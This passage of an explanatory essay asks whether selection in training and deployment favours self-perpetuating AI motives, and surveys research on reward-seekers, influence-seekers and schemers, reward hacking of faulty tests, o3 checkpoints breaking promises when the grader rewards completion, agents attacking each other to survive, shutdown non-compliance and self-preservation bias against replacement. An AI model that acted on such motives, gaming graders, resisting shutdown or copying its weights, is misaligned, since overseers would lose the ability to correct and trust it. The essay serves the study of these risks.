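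But selection also worked against attachment. Wu notes that OpenAI presented lower levels of unhealthy emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. Cost matters too, since Anthropic says the expense of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates that model's retirement to 5 January 2026, but the technology site The Decoder reports that its popularity made it the first candidate for an exception to the usual shutdown. Anthropic has made no similar commitment for later models. Two popular models at two companies don't establish a trend, but they show that attachment can affect which models survive.

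Estep thinks people already do most of what Omohundro and Bostrom expected AI to do for itself. Companies protect their models from attack, stop rivals from copying them, improve them and buy them more computing power. They do this for their own purposes, and the models need no final goal of their own. He writes that a language model contains goals "as a river contains water", because its users keep bringing new ones.

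His "instrumental succession" thesis is that this arrangement will gradually move inside the AI. He imagines a car with two sets of controls, one for a person and one for an AI that learns from everything the person does. The AI takes over more and more of the driving until the person's controls no longer work. As evidence that people are already handing over control, he cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

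The argument that people act on AI's behalf is convincing, but their help makes a self-perpetuating motive less necessary. Just as the Qβ RNA didn't need the gene for its copying enzyme in the tube, a model gains little from wanting to maintain itself while a company maintains it. Companies' support for a model also has limits. OpenAI protected GPT-4o from theft and then retired it, so the company was preserving its business and product line.

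The succession itself is harder to establish. An AI could do nearly all of a company's programming without deciding what to protect or caring whether the company kept using it. Estep's prediction would have better support if companies let an AI decide which models to retire or how much computing power to buy for them, and the AI then favoured itself or its successors.

### Could people and AI become a joint individual?

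People and AI might also come to reproduce as a unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) compares this possibility to the origin of complex cells, when two independent microbes merged. One became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, and the descendants of both now reproduce together.

His proposal doesn't require putting AI into anyone's body. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI device, and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's. By Lewontin's conditions, selection could then act on each person and device as a pair, if differences between pairs affected how many children people had and carried over to the children's devices.

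Rainey calls an outside arrangement of this kind a scaffold. In one experiment, his laboratory put mixed communities of red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both colours survived when they chose the communities closest to an even mix. The bacteria had no tendency to form communities, but the researchers' rules made whole communities compete. Rainey expects that continued selection would make partners depend on each other until they no longer needed the scaffold.

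He calls such a transition between people and AI "imminently realizable". The legal rule might be possible soon, but its evolutionary effects would probably be slow. If 1% of pairs had an arrangement that gave them 5% more children, the arrangement would take about 94 human generations, or 2,800 years, to spread to half the population. Models that lasted as long as GPT-4o did in ChatGPT would be replaced about 17 times in each 30-year generation. Children would also pick up AI habits from their friends, which would make them less like their parents. And if nearly everyone used the same few models, the pairs might differ too little for selection to matter.

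In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes two other possibilities. AI that persists without reproducing could change which people have more children, but it wouldn't form a joint individual with them, because the combination would have no offspring. AI that reproduced independently could become a partner, as the ancestor of the mitochondrion did, if its reproductive interests became aligned with people's.

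Companies might become units of selection sooner than families. Rainey suggests that if a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in portable AI, someone could copy them to a new place and recruit new people around them. The new company would resemble its parent, and markets could then select among lineages of companies. Whether employees kept their jobs would depend on how well they fitted in with the AI's routines.

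In any such combination, selection would favour motives that helped the whole reproduce, and could work against self-perpetuating motives in its parts. A body's cells mostly stop dividing when the body needs them to, and those that don't can become cancers. Rainey warns that inventing AI wouldn't guarantee people the controlling role. The mitochondrion's ancestor was an independent organism, but it lost most of its genes, and mitochondria now work under the control of the nucleus.

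## What does training select for inside an AI model?

Most of what passes from one AI model to its successors is in the weights, which are set by training. Training strengthens some of a model's habits and weakens others, depending on how well the resulting behaviour scores, so a kind of selection happens inside each model before any company decides which models to keep. If training regularly produced models that cared above all about their own continuation, the selection argument would apply to AI even if no model ever escaped or competed in the wild.

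### How reinforcement learning works

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The grader can be a program, such as a set of tests that code must pass, or another model that estimates how much people would like an answer. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

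Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug. In two, it reads the error message first, and its code passes the tests. In the other two, it guesses, and its code fails. The training update makes the model more likely to read error messages, even though the grade depended only on the test results.

Training adjusts a single set of weights, so nothing reproduces or dies. But the weights contain many computations that influence what the model does, and these can gain or lose influence. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a computation a "cognitive pattern" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). One of their examples is a circuit that makes an AI grab any trash it sees. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. Mallen and Shlegeris measure a pattern's influence by how much the AI's actions would change without it, and in how many situations.

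Some cognitive patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI believes will lead to a certain result. The result could be high reward, long-term power, or something as minor as a closing bracket after every opening bracket. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" to describe and predict behaviour, and don't claim that a neural network has a separate part for each one.

### Selection by repeated multiplication

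The arithmetic of this process closely resembles evolution. As *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows, dividing the replicator equation by a type's share gives

d(ln xᵢ)/dt = fᵢ − f̄

The logarithm of a type's share, xᵢ, changes at a rate equal to the type's fitness minus the average fitness. In a population of animals, xᵢ is the proportion that belongs to the type. In training, it can be the probability that a model uses a particular strategy, with reward in place of fitness. When two strategies compete, the logarithm of the odds between them changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, because the average cancels out.

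Suppose one pattern determines what a model does in 90% of cases and another in the remaining 10%. If each update adds 0.01 to the second pattern's log-odds, it multiplies that pattern's odds by about 1.01. The second pattern starts at odds of 1 to 9, so it reaches even odds after ln 9 / 0.01, or about 220, updates.

| Updates | First pattern | Second pattern | Log-odds of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
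| 0 | 90% | 10% | −2.2 |
| 220 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 440 | 10% | 90% | +2.2 |
| 680 | 1% | 99% | +4.6 |

In 1997, Börgers and Sarin proved that a simple form of trial-and-error learning approaches the replicator equation as its steps become smaller, a result that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recounts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for language models that has the same form plus random noise. In that equation, an answer's growth depends partly on how training on other answers affects it. The same weights produce every answer, so training on one task can change how the model does another.

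Another problem is that there is no agreed way to divide a neural network into competing computations, whereas biologists can usually say where an organism ends. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started with a Darwinian picture of circuits but came to think that it takes for granted what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, which is the confusing part and changes the picture's predictions. The two patterns in the table are therefore a useful simplification, and nobody could count them just by inspecting a model.

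### Which motives does training strengthen?

In Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, a cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select it. The result also depends on how likely the pattern was to arise in the first place. They compare this to Bayesian reasoning, which combines a prior probability with new evidence. In the example above, the starting odds of 1 to 9 are the prior.

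For the first part, they draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a model that judges its answers. In simplified form, the chain is:

1. The AI's actions affect how many tests the code passes and how highly the judge rates it.
2. These results determine the reward for that attempt, or "episode".
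3. The reward determines how much influence the pattern will have when people put the AI to work.
4. That influence affects the long-term future, including who has power and perhaps how many paperclips there are.

A motive's target determines its place on this graph. The target of a motive to pass tests is near the beginning, and the target of a motive to fill the world with paperclips is at the end. Both motives can do well in training, because an AI that pursues either target may get high rewards along the way.

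An AI can also want something that does not itself affect training, such as a large number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If its best way to raise the number is to pass more tests, training strengthens the motive, because passing tests also raises the real reward. If it learns to edit the file directly, it can raise the number without raising the real reward, so training does not strengthen the motive. Training can therefore favor this motive in a weak model but not in a more capable one.

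The motive that developers intended may not score highest. Suppose one of ten tests mistakenly expects a wrong answer. The judge awards up to five points and gives the fifth only for confident comments, whether or not the confidence is justified. An AI motivated only to write correct code passes nine tests and gets four points from the judge, for a total of 13. An AI that also satisfies the faulty test and writes confident comments gets 15. As long as the reward has such flaws, training favours the second AI's behaviour.

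### Three kinds of highly fit motive

An AI could have very different reasons for getting the 15. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three main kinds.

Fitness-seekers pursue selection, or something that closely causes it, for its own sake. The most familiar kind is the reward-seeker, whose final goal is a high score. An influence-seeker wants to keep influencing what the AI does, and will give up reward now if that helps it keep its influence.

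A schemer seeks to be selected as a means to something else it wants. For example, an AI that wants paperclips in the distant future may score well in training because it expects to gain power afterwards.

The third kind is a mixture of narrow motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a "kludge". One motive might be to pass tests, another to satisfy faulty tests, and a third to sound confident. None of them concerns the AI's future, but together they can produce the same score. Some may apply only in certain situations. For example, Anthropic researchers created a model that sought to exploit flaws in its reward when writing code but behaved well in ordinary conversation.

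These motives can produce identical behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive.

| Motive | Why it scores well in training | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It wants the score | Takes the reward, even if this means developers will retrain it |
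| Influence-seeking | It wants to remain influential | Refuses, to avoid retraining |
| Scheming | It wants power later for some other goal | Usually refuses, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Each motive suits some of the tasks | Depends on the mixture |

This partly supports the selection argument. All four rows describe motives that help perpetuate themselves, which fits the behavioural claim, but only the influence-seeker has something like self-perpetuation as its final goal. A reward-seeker can knowingly sacrifice its future for a higher score now. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an even more short-sighted type, which wants only the most reinforcement for its current action and doesn't care about its other actions in the same episode.

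The influence-seeker also does not necessarily want the whole model to survive. Training selects among cognitive patterns, so the influence-seeker may want to perpetuate only one disposition among many. If retraining removed everything else and left that disposition in control of the model's behaviour, the influence-seeker would have succeeded, even if users no longer recognised the model.

Schemers have a disadvantage compared with the others. If a schemer sees a better way to get paperclips than being selected, it may try it, for example by copying its weights to another computer or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Developers who catch it will probably retrain it or stop using it. It also has to tell real opportunities from traps, and a single mistake could expose it.

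Training could also turn a schemer into a reward-seeker. During training, a schemer may never need to do anything except seek reward, so the computations that connect reward to its distant goal would go unused and could gradually disappear. Spiegelman's RNA changed in a similar way, losing the parts it didn't need in the test tube.

### Do models learn to please their graders?

When a grader rewards what developers want, it is hard to tell which of the two a model is following. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI made the two differ by changing what a model believed about its grader, then measured how much its behaviour changed.

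Researchers fine-tuned a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described a grader's preferences. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one set of documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy of the model trained on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes more of the style that its own documents attribute to the grader, both are following the grader.

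The method works well only if the two preferences conflict. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preferences, and the models guessed that other authorities agreed. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents said that a certain style was preferred under European Union law, the model reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. The method worked much better with conflicting preferences, and correctly identified whether a model had been trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, at least on short programming tasks.

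Højmark and colleagues then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, versions saved at different stages of training. The training run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They started with trivial matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, so that no answer was better than another. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side more strongly with the grader against users, developers and the law. Their preferences among those other three authorities changed comparatively little, so training had increased their attention to the grader in particular.

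In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
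|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. After it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise nine times out of ten. Its honesty depended largely on whether it expected a reward.

Training a model to exploit flaws in its tests can have a similar effect. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to do this favoured the grader by 86 points on one matter of style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, reports that a similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Redwood Research, which trained both modified models, already thought that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

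These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but they don't show how common it is. They come mainly from coding tasks, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This might be because the two models differed in the amount or variety of their reinforcement learning, but nobody has shown this.

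The method also can't tell whether a model wants a grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later, since either motive could have led it to break the promise 87% of the time. The difference matters for the selection argument. A model that only wants a high score should accept being shut down if the grader rewards that, while a model that wants the score in order to survive may resist once the grader no longer has power over it.

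### How traits spread, and why variety matters

Training can also spread traits that the grader never rewards directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks these "hitchhikers" with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe changes in gene frequency. If successors inherit a trait unchanged, Price's equation reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness / average fitness

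The covariance is positive if things with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. In training, reward can take the place of fitness. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of the confident answers are correct compared with 50% of the others. The grader gives one point for a correct answer, whatever its tone. The covariance between sounding confident and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025, and the average reward is 0.55. If an update scales the frequency of each answer in proportion to its reward, the share that sound confident rises by 0.025/0.55, from 50% to about 54.5%.

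A desire for self-preservation could spread in the same way if the answers it influenced scored better for some other reason. But if no answers have a trait, its covariance with the score is zero and selection can't increase the trait.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a broader framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test explanations that had mostly been verbal. The team checked the method on several training set-ups.

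The variety of the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and a simplified calculation shows why it could. Suppose a model gets 1,000 updates, divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has its own narrow habit that scores well, and reward-seeking scores equally well in all of them. Each update adds 0.01 to the strength of the habit in the environment where it occurs and 0.01 to the strength of reward-seeking in every environment. At the start, reward-seeking determines only one action in a thousand.

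| Environments | Gain in each narrow habit | Gain in reward-seeking | Final share of actions determined by reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 13% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 95% |

Reward-seeking becomes dominant because every environment strengthens it, while each habit gets only a fraction of the training. It does so without ever earning more reward than the habits do. In the more detailed toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough extra variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out less likely. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where habits do is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold cut in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

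This depends on lessons carrying over between environments. A comment on *Physics of RL* states this condition and adds that an AI that reasons about how to get reward may improve faster than one with fixed habits, even if it starts out less effective. But Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers might use only a handful of grading methods. One narrow motive for each could then be enough.

The same reasoning could favour an influence-seeker or a schemer, since their motives also apply everywhere. Variety therefore favours general motives over narrow ones, but not self-preservation in particular.

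### What limits this selection?

Later training starts with the model that pretraining produced. A model that has read billions of pages written by people can imitate helpful experts, flatterers and villains before it receives any reward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that what a model reads about AI in pretraining affects how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Later training weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point affects what reinforcement learning amplifies.

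Other considerations affect which motives are likely to arise. General motives may need fewer parameters than a long list of habits. Many possible long-term goals would make an AI scheme, which increases the chance that training will produce one of them. But scheming takes extra reasoning, so training may favour a model that pursues reward directly or uses a fast habit. Mallen and Shlegeris don't claim to know the net effect of these considerations.

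Selection also can't reward behaviour that a model never tries, so training can miss a rare form of cheating just as tests can miss a rare failure. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should therefore pay attention to the behaviours and motives a model explores. An AI that loses points for a crude form of cheating early in training may never try a subtler form that would have worked. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without discovering some of the cheating that their rewards would favour.

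They also acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. An AI might reflect on its motives and change them, or acquire new ones from a memory it shares with other copies. If future AI researchers shape each model's motives in fine detail, simple selection by reward may explain very little.

Developers can also change the selection pressures. They can correct faulty tests, or change the instructions to match what the grader rewards. If the instructions permit the model to exploit the tests, it can get the highest score without disobeying, so a motive to follow instructions has a better chance of surviving. Developers also test models before releasing them, which puts reward-seekers at a disadvantage because they may cheat when a test tempts them to.

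Repeated testing is the most plausible way for this kind of selection to produce self-perpetuating motives. Suppose 100 training runs produce 60 reward-seekers, 30 models with the intended motives and 10 influence-seekers. A test then removes 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the others. Of the 46 remaining models, 65% have the intended motives, up from 30%, but the share of influence-seekers has also risen, from 10% to 22%.

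The test remains informative if developers discard the models that fail and change the training method. If they instead train a model until it passes, it might acquire the intended motives, but it might only learn to distrust such offers or recognise tests. Redwood Research warns that such training could replace visible reward-seekers with influence-seekers or schemers. Developers in a race might accept that risk because the alternatives are to release a model with known problems or to fall behind.

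## What have self-copying programs and AI agents done in experiments?

People choose what an AI model is rewarded for in training, so training can't show what selection does when nobody is grading. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied ungraded selection more directly with small computer programs that copy themselves. These programs have no motives, so anything they do to perpetuate themselves can be done without one. More recent experiments use language models, which can at least write about wanting to survive.

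### Programs that evolve to copy themselves

In 1991, the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a virtual computer that ran short self-copying programs. The programs competed for processor time and memory, and their copies sometimes contained errors. Ray wrote the first program, the "ancestor", in 80 instructions. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues explain in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) that the only selective pressure was for rapid copying. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so the programs kept shrinking, and some could copy themselves with as few as 22 instructions.

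Other programs, about 45 instructions long, lost their copying routine, much as the Qβ RNA lost the gene for its copying enzyme. Tierra stopped programs from writing in each other's memory but let them run each other's instructions, so these "parasites" used a neighbour's routine to copy themselves. They could never replace all their hosts, because they couldn't copy themselves without a host's routine.

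Avida, which Christoph Adami and two colleagues created in 1993, lets researchers steer this process. A program gets extra processor time if it performs a task, such as adding two numbers. For example, a program might copy itself in 100 steps, or in 140 if it includes a routine for adding. Without a reward, the longer program makes only 71% as many copies in a given time. If the experimenter doubles the processor time of any program that can add, the longer program makes 43% more copies than the shorter one. Selection in Avida can therefore favour elaborate programs, but only because the experimenter rewards the tasks their extra code performs.

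Avida's software introduces most of the copying errors, at a rate the experimenter sets. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) built neural networks that make their own copying errors. Each network inherits a string of 100 bits that encodes its design. It learns to recognise handwritten digits and to reproduce strings of bits. It then copies its own string, and any mistakes become mutations in its offspring. Networks that are better than average at recognising digits have more offspring.

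A population of 1,000 networks adapted over 6,000 generations, and its mutation rate evolved too. The rate could evolve because each network inherits a setting that divides its training between digits and copying. This setting is about as close as such programs come to an inherited priority on self-perpetuation. Selection can't favour devoting all training to copying, because a network that learned only to copy itself would do very badly on digits and leave few offspring.

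### Copying that begins with random code

People wrote the first self-copying programs in Tierra and Avida. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started instead with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, such as copying a byte or repeating a loop. In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string and runs it, and the string can rewrite itself as it runs. The computer then cuts the string in half and returns both halves to the population.

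Nothing in this procedure rewards copying, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often without random mutation. A program that writes itself over its partner turns one copy into two, and 17 such doublings are enough to fill the population. An early copier can still fail, because its partner may overwrite it first. A single working copier added to a random population took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

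Whether copiers appear depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest hand-written copier was 60 bytes long. A modified version of SUBLEQ reduced this to 25 bytes, but no copier appeared in either version after billions of executions. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up at random about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. Many different strings might work, but copiers in such a language are still extremely rare.

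In 2024, the team concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote one another, and not from random changes. Some of the same researchers later built a detector that can recognise a copier before it spreads, and the results changed their minds. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, counted how many programs they had to test before finding the first one:

| How the programs arose | Programs tested before the first copier |
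|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one other useful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

With the right mixture of bytes, chance can produce self-copying programs faster than interaction does. But these programs can take over only if programs interact, because a program can't replace another without interacting with it. This fits the selection argument's premise about limited resources.

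Very simple copiers often do best. In Coreworld, an older system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, copiers of just two instructions often took over. When its creators added a more complex working copier, it failed to spread, and its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct. In another system, where programs are mathematical functions that act on one another, the whole population often turned into a function that returns whatever it receives, and so produces another copy of itself when applied to itself.

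Simpler programs don't always outcompete more complex ones, even without a reward like Avida's. Some Forth copiers carried a long stretch of otherwise useless code in front of the working part. This made them slower to copy, but it reduced the chance that the computer would start running them in the middle and hit an error.

These experiments are strong evidence for the behavioural claim that self-perpetuating types come to dominate. They also give reason to doubt that selection will produce self-perpetuating *minds*, because a mind is a very elaborate way of getting copied, and in Tierra extra code survived only if it helped a program replicate more than it slowed it down. The experiments can't show whether a desire to persist would help an agent that already has a mind, because none of these programs wanted anything.

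### Language-model agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had language models control agents on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from each food source, and died if it ran out. Agents could also reproduce, share energy or kill one another for it. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

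In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers then repeated the test, adding one sentence that told the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (without the extra sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
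| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, the extra sentence reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five to one, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone, and the instructions warned that stepping in it would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the route was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time. Refusing doesn't prove that an agent valued its life, since it might have refused only because dying would stop it from fetching the treasure.

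In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks, giving them memory, online accounts and a budget. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that spent its whole budget would "die". None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income an agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought its book of essays.

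The original software told each agent that it was a personal assistant and shouldn't pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed those instructions and described the agents as artificial life, after which the agents acted on their own initiative much more. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the new description from anything that emerged by itself. They also found the models much better at solving problems that people gave them than at finding and solving the problems that threatened their own survival. A motive to persist, even one that people wrote into the instructions, was not enough to make these agents good at persisting.

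### Do models resist being switched off?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a widely discussed experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Models were working through a series of questions when they learned that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models did, but the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the models count against a widespread tendency to resist. Critics have suggested that the models that resisted were trying to reconcile instructions to finish the questions and to let the shutdown happen.

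A newer study, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then recorded what a model did next. Each model could ask for a check of the request's digital signature to find out whether it was genuine. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions.

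The researchers also tried unsigned requests and fake requests hidden in files that the agents read. The table gives results for four of the models on the tasks where non-compliance was most common.

| Model | Ignored a request it could check | Ignored a request it couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
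| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

In the second column, Fable 5 appears fairly resistant to requests to stop, but it was also very hard to fool, and it always stopped once it could check who was asking. Much of the apparent resistance in such tests may therefore be reasonable caution about a message that anyone could have written.

Suspicion doesn't explain every case, because some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. The reasons they gave were mostly about work. In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the tasks, the model put the task first, and in others it said the task was nearly finished. Many responses included no reason. Biyani and colleagues don't list a wish to go on existing as a separate reason, though they group some less common reasons as "other". Models' stated reasons may also differ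 from their real ones. The test would also miss an agent that would stop when asked but worked to prevent anyone from asking.

Models may be more prone to self-preservation when they face replacement than when they face shutdown. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of an existing AI system and of a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the existing system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the replacement in the first role but supported it in the second. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40%.

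### A disposition to survive, or an imitation of one?

These results have two main explanations. One is that training has given models a real disposition to preserve themselves, which appears when they are threatened. The other is that models imitate what people write about survival when cues in the scenario call for that kind of story. Masumori and Ikegami favour a mixture of the two. They write of "genuine survival instincts", but suggest that models learned them from human text, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) similarly describes training data as a kind of "genetic memory".

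The best evidence that models have a disposition toward self-preservation comes from their internal activity. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a "persona vector" for self-preservation, a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to that character trait. Adjusting the pattern changes how the model behaves, so something inside the model influences what it does in these scenarios, beyond the words of a particular prompt. But a model that can portray many characters presumably needs to represent internally how much each one wants to live.

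Another test is to change the cues but not the danger. A model disposed to preserve itself should then behave much the same. GPT-4o largely stopped attacking after one sentence about a game, although its agent would still starve. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often, which better fits a disposition to preserve itself. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents competed to survive, but disappeared when all survived and competed for mates. The danger changed there along with the cues, so either the cues or such a disposition could explain the result.

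The replacement test seems to me to support imitation as the explanation. The same model argued for keeping the old system when the prompt assigned it that system's role, and for scrapping the old system when the prompt assigned it the successor's role. A model that protected its own weights would have no obvious reason to favour either of two imaginary systems. Migliarini and colleagues found that the bias towards the assigned role was smaller when they described the successor as a continuation of the model, and in models that reasoned for longer.

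So far, much of this behaviour depends on cues, though a few results suggest something more stable. An agent that plays the part of a desperate survivor only when cued can still do real damage. Selection could also act on cued behaviour, because a habit that models picked up from novels could spread as readily as any other if it helped them get copied and their successors inherited it.

### The experiment nobody has run

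The survival tests can't show whether such habits would spread. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, parents and offspring run on the same model with the same basic instructions, so it makes no difference to later generations which agents die. Language models have also copied themselves in tests, but selection can't favor one exact copy over another.

Two experiments come closer. *TerraLingua* (2026) gives each agent scores for personality traits such as agreeableness, dominance and honesty, which its offspring inherit with random changes. Agents live for at most 100 steps, and a simulation can last 3,000, so it can span many generations. Agents often shared energy and rarely killed one another. One posted a false warning about scarce food to keep others away, and another announced, "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." But none of the inherited scores measures how much an agent wants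 to continue.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let agents' instructions evolve. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. In one market, agents lost 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid 1 unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose instructions were an altered copy of those used by one of the five most profitable agents. They ran each version ten times, along with a control in which they removed agents at random.

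| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Bankruptcy explains the second row. An agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth, while one that writes fewer than 100 can last forever. The surviving agents' instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The model needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so accuracy collapsed along with length, even though nothing in this market penalised accuracy.

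The agents didn't know the market's rules, got no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have been trying to stay solvent. The experiment illustrates the behavioural claim again, this time with a capable language model instead of an 80-instruction program. It doesn't test the motive claim, because the inherited differences were in how the agents did sums, not in their motives. The experimenters also chose what the market would reward.

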